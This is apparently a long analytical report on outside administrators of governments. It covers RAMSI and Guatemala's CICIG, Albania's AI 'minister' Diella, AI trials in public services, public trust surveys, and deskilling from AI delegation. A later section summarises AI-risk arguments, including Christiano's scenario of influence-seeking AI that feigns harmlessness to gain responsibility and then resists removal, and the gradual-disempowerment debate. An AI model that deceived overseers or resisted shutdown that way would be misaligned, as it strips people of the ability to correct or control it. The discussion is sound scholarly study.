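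One prime minister, Manasseh Sogavare, did turn against the mission. After taking office in 2006, he quarrelled with Australia over its influence, and RAMSI police took part in a raid on his office that October. In December his government barred the Australian police commissioner from returning to the country. A year later parliament removed Sogavare in a vote of no confidence, and his successor supported RAMSI. Sogavare had other enemies, so popular support for the mission may not have caused his removal, but parliament never used its power to send the mission home.

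RAMSI's soldiers left in 2013, and the mission closed by agreement in June 2017. Solomon Islanders had taken over its work slowly. The mission had overseen the removal of about 400 police officers by February 2004, and good replacements were hard to find. In 2014, Matanock doubted that local institutions were ready.

The militias did not return after 2017. In November 2021, however, rioters burned much of the capital's Chinatown, and the government asked Australia and its neighbours for police. The riot suggests that the local force still could not handle a serious emergency alone. It is poor evidence that performance collapsed once the foreigners left, because rioters had also burned Chinatown in 2006, when RAMSI was there.

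### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, but networks that grew out of military intelligence kept stealing from the state and killing people who got in their way. According to International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018), about 93 per cent of murders in 2006 went unsolved. Human rights groups wanted an international body to investigate the networks.

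A 2003 agreement would have let foreigners prosecute cases in Guatemala. Congress was hostile to it, and the Constitutional Court held that only the public prosecutor could prosecute (Open Society Justice Initiative, *Against the Odds*, 2016). The next government negotiated a weaker version with the United Nations. Congress approved it in August 2007, a few months after Guatemalan police officers were involved in the murder of three Salvadoran politicians.

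The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), funded almost entirely by foreign donors, could choose what to investigate. It could take part in trials only alongside a special unit of Guatemalan prosecutors, and Guatemalan judges decided the cases. Congress adopted several of the laws that CICIG staff drafted, including rules on wiretaps, plea bargains and witness protection.

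Some politicians benefited from having an independent investigator. In 2009 a lawyer named Rodrigo Rosenberg left a video blaming President Álvaro Colom for his murder. CICIG found that Rosenberg had arranged his own death. The finding cleared Colom and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons From Guatemala's Commission Against Impunity*, established the commission's reputation. In 2018 CICIG and the attorney general's office charged Colom and twelve of his ministers with embezzlement.

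The commission's most famous case became public in April 2015, when its head, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, and the attorney general's office published evidence from tapped telephones that customs officials were taking bribes to reduce import duties. Guatemalans protested every week for months, and the vice president, Roxana Baldetti, and the president, Otto Pérez Molina, both resigned and went to jail.

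Over twelve years, CICIG's investigations led to charges against 1,540 people in 120 cases. *¿Una iniciativa demasiado exitosa?* (Call and Hallock 2020) puts the total cost at $209 million, or about $136,000 for each person charged. Matanock found that by early 2011 prosecutors had won convictions in seven of the eleven cases CICIG co-prosecuted. In 2008, only about 2 per cent of murder cases with charges had ended in a conviction. Eleven cases is a small sample, but CICIG chose ones that seemed likely to fail without it.

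CICIG's effect on the murder rate is less certain. International Crisis Group compared Guatemala with a weighted average of nine countries in the region whose murder rates had followed a similar path before 2007. It found that Guatemala's rate then fell by an average of 5 per cent a year while the others' rose by 1 per cent, and estimated that CICIG had helped prevent more than 4,500 murders by 2017. But the comparison stopped in 2014, so its estimate for 2015–2017 is an extrapolation. Guatemala's rate also kept rising until 2009.

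Matanock compared Guatemala with El Salvador and Honduras and found no clear change in Guatemala's murder trend after 2007, when the UN-backed commission CICIG was set up. *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution* (Trejo and Nieto-Matiz, 2023) agrees with International Crisis Group that CICIG helped reduce murders. A smaller effect than these two studies found would fit all this evidence, since the share of murders that police solved rose from 7 to 28 per cent between 2006 and 2013.

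The commission changed less outside its own cases. In *The End of the CICIG Era*, the consultant Douglas Farah points out that 98 per cent of crimes went unpunished in 2018, about the same as in 2002.

### How many Guatemalans wanted to keep it

| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University, 2017 | Whether they trusted CICIG | 70% did, 18% did not |
| Vanderbilt University, early 2019 | Whether they trusted CICIG | More than 50% did |
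| Vanderbilt University, early 2019 | Whether the president should end its mandate at once | 47% against, 43% in favour, 10% in the middle |
| ProDatos, 2019 | Whether they supported its work | 72% did |

In 2017, 33 per cent of Guatemalans trusted the government of President Jimmy Morales, less than half the figure for CICIG. The English version of Call and Hallock's study, *Too Much Success?* (2020), reports that support for the commission never fell below 70 per cent in its last years. CICIG (2019) itself publicised the ProDatos result. Azpuru (2019), in *Estudio de la cultura política de la democracia en Guatemala, 2019*, reports less favourable Vanderbilt figures for early 2019. Trust in CICIG had fallen since 2017, and people were almost evenly divided on whether to close it immediately.

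Most Guatemalans welcomed CICIG, but by early 2019 fewer than half opposed closing it at once. Many evidently thought well of the commission's work but would not object strongly if it left. The wording of the survey questions explains some of this gap, and two years of attacks by the president may also have contributed.

Guatemalans' trust in the foreigners also did not extend to the state. In a national survey experiment described in *Untouchable Forces* (2020), people who learned that CICIG was investigating a crime thought it more likely that the culprits would be caught and convicted, but the commission's reputation did not carry over to the state's own security forces. The prosecutors' office may have been an exception, because in 2019 people trusted it more than any other part of the justice system.

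### The president under investigation

Morales, a former television comedian, won the presidency in 2015 by campaigning against corruption. He supported CICIG at first and in 2016 asked the United Nations to extend its mandate to 2019. Then its investigators charged his brother and son over false invoices worth $25,000. In August 2017 Velásquez and the attorney general asked to have the president's immunity removed so that they could investigate illegal funding of his campaign. Morales ordered Velásquez to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order.

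President Morales then gradually weakened the commission. Early in 2018 he dismissed the interior minister and the police chief, who had both worked with it, and the new minister withdrew police officers assigned to protect it. On 31 August, surrounded by dozens of military officers, Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate. A few days later the government refused to let Velásquez back into the country. The court overruled that decision too, but he ran the commission from abroad until it closed in September 2019.

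Other powerful people had reasons to help Morales against CICIG. The commission was investigating the finances of several parties, and in October 2018 Congress voted 82 to 39 to preserve his immunity. Business owners hired lobbyists in Washington to discredit CICIG, which had relied on the United States for money and diplomatic support. Morales also pleased the Trump administration by moving Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The administration was ambivalent as he shut CICIG down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemala under pressure from Trump goes to the polls* (2019).

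Events in 2015 show how much this mattered. Pérez Molina's government had also been looking for a way to end the mandate, and an official told International Crisis Group of orders to write a report that would make CICIG look ineffective. Pérez Molina renewed the mandate a week after the customs scandal broke, as American diplomats pressed for an extension. In 2018 thousands protested against Morales's decision, but fewer than in 2015, and Washington's support was much weaker.

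Voters had little chance to reverse the decision. The courts kept Thelma Aldana, the former attorney general who had worked with Velásquez, out of the 2019 presidential election. CICIG had previously investigated both candidates in the runoff, and the winner, Alejandro Giammattei, refused to bring the commission back (Latin America Reports, *Farewell to Guatemala's anti-corruption commission*, 2019).

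CICIG's critics blame its own conduct. Farah calls it politically tone-deaf and says it strayed beyond its mandate. International Crisis Group, which wanted to save the commission, thought it had wasted political capital by pursuing President Morales's relatives in a case with no evident link to violent crime. Call and Hallock reject most of the complaints but accept that CICIG answered to no representative body. A more cautious commission might have lasted longer. But Pérez Molina's government had turned against it before the Morales case, and a commission that left presidents alone would have given up much of the work that made people trust it.

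The dismissal condition has to be adjusted for this case. CICIG gave the government no surplus (F), and most of the benefit of its work went to the public. For Morales, F was negative, because the commission threatened his family and his own freedom. The loss from reprisals (L) shrank when the US government lost interest. Closing CICIG could therefore benefit Morales, who made the decision, even if it made the country worse off. Public approval would have protected the commission only if enough people had been ready to punish him for closing it.

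Guatemalan prosecutors had learned to do much of CICIG's work. Farah argues that CICIG acted as though it would stay forever and trained too few of them, but the special unit kept investigating after 2019. In December 2022 a Guatemalan court convicted Pérez Molina and Baldetti in the customs case. By then many of the people CICIG had worked with were gone. The attorney general had dismissed the unit's head, Juan Francisco Sandoval, in July 2021, and he fled the country, as did other prosecutors and judges. The officials who had wanted the foreigners out also wanted their local successors out. Guatemala lost local expertise because its government drove out the people who had it, not because their skills decayed through disuse.

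### Fixed terms and repeated extensions

All of these arrangements had an end date or an exit clause, which may have made them easier to end than an agency with no fixed term.

| Arrangement | Original terms | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Agents in Mozambique | Three-year contract | Until the mid-2000s |
| RAMSI | Yearly review, with exit by parliamentary vote | 14 years |
| CICIG | Two-year mandate, for a task expected to take three to five years | 12 years |

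The governments had many chances to let the outsiders go without breaking an agreement, but for years they kept them. CICIG's two-year terms imply five renewals, although International Crisis Group counts four. Leaders who still gained from the arrangement, or feared the reaction to ending it, were therefore unlikely to dismiss the outsiders when a term expired.

Morales's attempts to remove Velásquez and close CICIG early failed in court because the agreement bound Guatemala until September 2019. Once it expired, he needed neither the court's permission nor a vote in Congress to end the commission. CICIG's supporters had to secure a new decision from the president every two years, so a single refusal was enough to close it.

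## AI in government and public willingness to accept it, 2025–2026

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has argued for artificial intelligence much as earlier governments argued for foreign customs officers. "We are a country of cousins," he said in January 2026, adding that it was not easy to be fair in such a country, according to *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report. In September 2025 he had given a cabinet post to Diella, an AI system, which has no relatives to favour. It was to oversee all the state's purchases of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama called it immune to bribes and intimidation and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

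### What Diella does

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians apply for hundreds of public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed the chatbot and runs the portal. The appointment changed Diella's title more than its powers. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* cites a decree of 19 September 2025 that made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry. The day before, Diella's avatar had appeared on a screen in parliament with a speech that described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

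That December a special court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes and that the authorities ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. If the accusations are true, the officials in charge of Diella, an AI minister presented as incorruptible, were taking bribes. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, however, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the software.

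There are conflicting accounts of Diella's work. According to the summary of the New York Times report, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Two months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot. An Albanian IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

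The government's own account supports Shehu. On 17 November 2026 it presented a new model of centralised procurement, and the headline of Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), on the public broadcaster's website, named "Minister Diella" as the presenter. In his speech at the event, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to start and that Diella was being prepared to help at every stage. It would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect documents for a bid. It would also supervise the drafting of specifications, the setting of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. In its introduction to the speech, the agency adds that humans will continue to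 make the decisions.

Fourteen months after its appointment, Diella was helping people use a website and was not awarding contracts. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

Rama's speech also gave reason to think Albania could reform procurement without AI. He said that officials negotiated 31 per cent of procurement procedures directly with a supplier, without competition, in 2012, and that the share had fallen to 2.4 per cent by 2025. Only 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If these figures reflect real competition, people and ordinary rules had achieved most of the improvement before Diella had any part in tenders.

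The AKSHI case is a reason to doubt statistics on competition for tenders. Prosecutors accuse businessmen of sham participation in the agency's tenders, and sham bidders make a rigged tender look competitive in the statistics. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) found that corruption risks in public procurement persisted and that 86 per cent of Albanians considered corruption widespread. Albanians would find it easy to welcome an honest outsider under these conditions, but they have not yet seen one at work.

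### What trials and audits have measured

Other governments have tested AI on narrower jobs. The results look better or worse depending on what the testers compared it with.

An audit of Canada's tax agency produced the comparison most favourable to AI. In October 2025 the country's auditor general reported that call-centre staff had answered only 17 per cent of general questions about personal tax correctly. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, got two of six test questions right, while other publicly available AI tools got five. Six questions are far too few to establish an accuracy rate, and explaining a tax rule is easier than deciding a disputed case. Still, the audit gave Canadians good reason to try a chatbot before phoning the agency. Charlie's score also suggests that a government's AI may be worse than the tools its citizens already use.

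Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools on asylum claims, where a mistake can do much more harm, and published the results in 2025. One summarised interview transcripts and saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. The other searched policy documents about applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. With both tools, a person still decided the claim. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the trial. In ordinary use, officials would have to find such summaries themselves, which would reduce the time saved.

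The British government has used machine learning to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It reported that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky claims. This is a weak test, because an experienced caseworker should also do better than chance. An internal review released in late 2024 had found that the model selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality.

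Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a model that decided which welfare applications needed investigation, and took unusual care to remove bias from it. In 2025 journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published a reconstruction of its 2023 live pilot. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and new biases had appeared. The city abandoned the model, which it could do easily because its caseworkers had never stopped doing the job.

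Most deployments have no comparable test. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) lists AI for tax audits at the Internal Revenue Service as in active use, but the only results it gives are counts of returns and fraud cases. Readers cannot tell from these counts how many honest taxpayers the system flagged or how many cheats it missed.

These results support using AI as an assistant to explain rules and read documents. They are much weaker evidence that AI would decide cases better than officials do. The systems in the British and Dutch trials were much less capable than the models available in late 2026, so a failure in 2023 is a poor guide to what a new trial would find.

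Two older scandals are a better guide to what happens when an automated system is wrong and nobody in charge wants to know about it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, checked welfare payments against people's annual income, spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. The government used this method to demand money from more than 400,000 people before accepting that the method was unlawful.

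In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It had used a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Harsh laws and stubborn officials also caused much of the harm. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Robodebt was simple arithmetic and the Dutch model was primitive by current standards, so neither indicates how accurate a modern AI system would be. But Rama's case for Diella rests on incorruptibility, not accuracy. Neither earlier system was open to bribery or nepotism, and an incorruptible system can still lead a government to take money from people who do not owe it.

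### Trust in chatbots and trust in governments

The survey result most favourable to AI administration comes from Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants in trust, but below family doctors and public research institutions.

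Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) words the finding differently, reporting that 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. These percentages don't show how many people trusted chatbots more than officials. The share who trusted only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58 per cent, if no one trusted both.

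The sample is also small for claims about global opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports about 4,000 participants over four rounds. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports 1,052 participants from 68 countries in the fourth round, an average of about 15 per country. People willing to join an online discussion about AI are probably more comfortable with it than the general public.

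The larger difficulty is that trusting "your chatbot" means trusting a product you chose and can close, whereas a tax assessor, human or artificial, can take your money without your consent. When Global Dialogues asked a question closer to government, whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their representatives, 37 per cent agreed, a large minority for such a radical idea.

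| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | 1,052 in 68 countries | Do you trust your chatbot, or elected officials, to act in your best interests? | 58% trusted the chatbot, 28% officials |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Several rounds, about 4,000 in all | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your representatives? | 37% agreed |
| Opinium for Nesta, 2025 | Over 2,000 UK adults | Do you trust the public sector to use AI responsibly? | 40% did |
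| Opinium for Nesta, 2025 | Over 2,000 UK adults | Is AI dangerous, and should the public sector avoid it? | 41% thought so |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

*The questions are paraphrased.*

The British figures come from *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025). They measure trust in the government as a user of AI, which may be low because people distrust the AI, the government or both. AI may therefore not make up for a lack of faith in officials, since the same officials would buy and run it.

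The American poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, covered the pace of AI development but not public services. Its result is compatible with the Global Dialogues figures, since a person can trust a chatbot more than a senator and still want AI companies to slow down.

Experiments come closer to the choice a government would face, because researchers can describe the same service with and without AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions and bail assessments. Some descriptions had people doing the work, and others had AI doing it more efficiently. A third set described the efficient AI but also mentioned a drawback: that nobody could understand its decisions, that the government could not easily stop using it, or that citizens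 had no way to appeal.

Efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the description mentioned a drawback, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Across all descriptions, 49 per cent of answers favoured less AI in government.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early gains win people over and hide problems that later turn them against the system. Their experiment supports the first half of this account better than the second. It showed that people dislike irreversible dependence when they read a paragraph describing it. It did not follow people through several years of fast, accurate tax refunds, after which they might worry less about losing control.

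Earlier studies also found that people wanted a human in charge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, in which people considered fully autonomous AI decisions illegitimate but accepted AI more when it supported officials. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites two 2022 studies. One found that citizens trusted people more than machines on tax matters. In the other, citizens preferred AI for general policies affecting most of the population, and a human for individual requests. Participants in all three studies had probably never used anything like the AI models of 2026, so their views of machine competence are out of date. Their preference for a person who would listen to their case may have lasted better.

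Public acceptance of AI in government should also depend on how good the existing officials are. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey across the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries. Most people were sceptical of government AI, although many were neutral or did not know. They were readier to believe that it would improve service and efficiency than that it would be fair and transparent. The survey also found that 68 per cent of recent users of administrative services were satisfied with them. These people have little reason to want AI to replace the officials. AI administration should appeal more where officials demand bribes, but citizens there also have the most reason to distrust whoever controls the AI.

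### Officials can adopt AI without public consent

Governments can introduce AI before most citizens prefer it, because citizens can't switch tax offices the way they can switch banks if they dislike a chatbot. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in AI was falling even as people used it more, and ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories. If people keep using products they distrust when they are free to stop, their distrust is unlikely to keep AI out of government offices they have to use.

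Officials have their own reasons to adopt AI, most obviously to save money. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. A minister under pressure to cut costs will find the first result easier to use in a budget. Australia's government introduced Robodebt to save money, and the expected savings gave ministers a reason to ignore complaints.

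Governments also compete for prestige. Rama wants Albanian procurement to be a model of innovation as the country tries to join the European Union. Shehu reports that in February 2026 Diella won an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries from over 100 countries. Diella was a chatbot at the time, so the government was gaining prestige from AI administration before it had any. The heads of the agency that ran Diella were under investigation when it won.

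People in authority may also like the idea of AI decision-making more than those they govern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47 per cent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about it, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers. The survey is old, but the gap makes sense because executives usually imagine giving the system its instructions, while workers are more likely to imagine receiving its decisions. Italian civil servants in a 2024 study also had positive attitudes to AI, but they saw it as adding to their work rather than replacing it.

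The same separation between the people who choose an administrator and those who live under it existed in China, where finance ministers protected the Salt Inspectorate while villagers marched against its tax. Public opposition can still end an automated scheme. A court challenge helped end Robodebt, and the Dutch scandal brought down a cabinet. In both countries, though, the opposition succeeded only after years of harm to people who had little influence when the scheme began. Public acceptance therefore has more effect on how long an AI administration lasts than on whether it starts.

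### Who would lose from honest tenders

The strongest resistance to an honest AI would probably come from people who never answer surveys about it. A clerk who took bribes to issue documents faster loses that income when applications move online, and can do little about it. According to the summary of the New York Times report, e-Albania and Diella have already bypassed many such officials. Companies that depend on government contracts have much more to lose and more ways to protect it.

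Tirana Times notes that firms that won AKSHI contracts tended to have very high profit margins. Companies linked to one of the alleged leaders of the tender scheme received about 2.1 billion lekë (roughly €20 million) from the agency. High margins show how much the winners could lose if tenders were honest, though they do not prove that any tender was rigged.

The methods that prosecutors describe would work just as well if an AI evaluated the tenders. Prosecutors allege that the group used violence and threats to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

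Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies could build a database for €9 million, €10 million and €12 million. If someone frightens off the two cheaper firms, an AI that evaluates bids without bias will award the contract at €12 million. An auditor who checks its reasoning will find no mistake, because the corruption took place before the system received any bids. A sham bid at €13 million would even make the tender look competitive. The system's clean record would make the result harder to challenge.

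A corrupt official could also write the specification so that only one firm qualifies, or alter the registers the AI uses. By comparing thousands of tenders, AI might detect some of this, such as the same companies always losing to each other or a specification that matches one firm's product. But someone has to act on the warning, and if it goes to a friendly official, the AI adviser would be as easy to ignore as Cumberland was in Peru's customs.

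Whoever runs the system has the best opportunity to capture it. AKSHI controls the infrastructure behind Diella, and the decree of September 2025 makes the prime minister the responsible minister. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. If the agency that runs the AI also keeps the logs, an auditor can see only what the agency has preserved, whereas a foreign inspector could at least resign and tell the newspapers what he had seen.

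Politicians can also undermine fair tender rules by protecting the people who break them. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, who brought the AKSHI case, are a human institution with a growing record of convictions. The European Commission reports that in March 2026 parliament refused their request to lift the immunity of a member accused of violating equality in tenders, much as Guatemala's Congress had shielded its president from CICIG. Members of the ruling majority also proposed widening the group of officials whom courts cannot suspend during criminal proceedings. At the same time, Rama's government was preparing to give an AI system a larger role in awarding contracts.

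## The argument that AI administration could not be dismissed, 2019–2026

Albania could switch off Diella and lose little, because people still award the country's contracts. AI risk researchers worry about a later stage, when a government has handed over so much work to AI that it can no longer take the work back.

### From useful services to lost control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential early account, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways people could lose control to AI without a sudden attack. In one, AI becomes very good at meeting targets that are easy to measure. Police can lower reported crime by solving cases or by discouraging complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error will do whatever lowers the figure. People notice and set better targets, until the systems become too complex for them to correct.

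In the other scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless in order to gain more responsibility. They change their behaviour only when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano imagined military leaders giving an order and finding it ignored.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people could not reverse delegation on this scale because they would have no other options and because the AI systems could stop them. In the dismissal condition, having no other options means that N, the yield of a native replacement, is low, and an administrator that can stop its own removal makes L, the loss from reprisals, very high.

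### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of a paper they had released that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not assume that any AI system seeks power. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state simply because AI does most jobs better. Their argument about the state has five steps:

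1. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. This gives citizens some protection even where their votes count for little, because they can withhold money or work.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, and states that keep people in these jobs fall behind those that do not.
3. More tax revenue comes from businesses that employ few people, so governments have less reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need.
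4. Politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what they mean, and people find the results harder to follow or challenge.
5. Elections continue but change less, and automated security forces make a revolt unlikely to succeed.

Queralt similarly argued that nineteenth-century rulers preferred foreign loans because borrowing abroad spared them from bargaining with taxpayers. The Ottoman and Chinese governments had trouble dismissing a foreign agency, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a deeper loss, in which citizens also lose influence over the government that would have to order the dismissal.

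Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, accepts part of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that most citizens could lose influence, but thinks they would lose it to the people who own AI companies and run governments. If AI systems did what those owners and leaders wanted, truthful AI advisers could warn them of threats to their position, and the group would be small enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

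Kulveit replied to critics in a February 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, arguing that people who expect the state to control the economy, or culture to restrain the state, are relying on one institution to correct another. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they fail if all institutions come to depend less on people at the same time.

Defenders of the paper also doubt that formal power stays real. Britain's tax authority, which descends from the medieval customs, still collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say over it. This example shows that authority can become nominal, but hardly that it is lost unnoticed, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

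Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the paper leaves out this sort of conflict, since its feedback loops all make the problem worse and nobody organises effective opposition. He expects workers who lose their jobs to resist, and Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds. The history of foreign agencies supports his expectation of resistance, since Persian merchants helped to force out Naus and Egyptians rose against British rule in 1919. But both protests came years after the foreigners had taken charge.

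Davidson has the stronger argument on whether everyone would lose power. But a government can become unable to manage without AI even if the AI does exactly what ministers ask, and that is enough to make the AI difficult to dismiss.

### Doctors who had used AI

AI could keep raising F, the benefit a government gets from its administrator, in the dismissal condition **N + V > F + L + S**. Hart's officers probably assessed a cargo in 1900 much as they had in 1870, whereas AI systems improve every few months. The gap between F and N can therefore widen even if human officials get no worse.

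N may also fall because officials lose their skills, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marked suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

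Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to AI. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

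The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the two groups probably differed in other ways. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

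A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Its percentages are for examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

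| Doctors | Detection without AI, before using it | Detection without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The apparent improvement among inexperienced Norwegian doctors almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study also found no decline, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, although the study's team included developers of the AI system.

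The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Most of the Norwegians then did dozens or hundreds of examinations without it, and may have regained any lost habits as they worked. If skills return that quickly, a government would face a higher S, the cost of switching, but no lasting fall in N.

Doctors also still get much of their practice when the AI is on, because they guide the camera and look at the screen. Officials in a tax office that has automated assessment may get no practice.

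### When delegation feeds on itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled what happens when people delegate more because AI does better than they do. They measured a person's skill, θ, from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill, θₐ, on the same scale. The share of tasks the person delegates, p, changes at this rate:

**dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]**

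The squared terms measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work, and κ sets the speed of change. Delegation grows whenever the person does worse than the AI. A person's skill improves with the tasks they do themselves and decays with those they delegate.

In the long run, almost everyone in the model ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. A small initial difference can determine which outcome they reach. Better AI makes the loss of skill more likely and prolongs the period in which delegation seems beneficial, so Davidson's hope of responding to problems as they emerge may be too optimistic.

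The outcome changes if an employer fixes p. Skill then settles at

**θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)**

where Δ is the strength of forgetting. With Δ set at 2, as in Huang and Vishnoi's main examples, someone who delegates 30 per cent of tasks keeps a skill of 0.54, while someone who delegates 90 per cent keeps only 0.05. These numbers depend on the assumed rate of forgetting and are not estimates for real officials. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a similar model in which people also delegate more because others around them do.

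People may not notice the loss. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for the condition in which someone prefers to delegate, can no longer do the work alone and denies or discounts what they have lost. Someone who could still do the work, or who knows what they have given up, may be delegating for good reasons. A minister with inverted preferences would place little value on control, so V could fall along with N. This makes welcomed dependence harder to interpret, since people may be pleased with an administrator partly because they have forgotten how to manage without it.

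### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can also become attached to a particular AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

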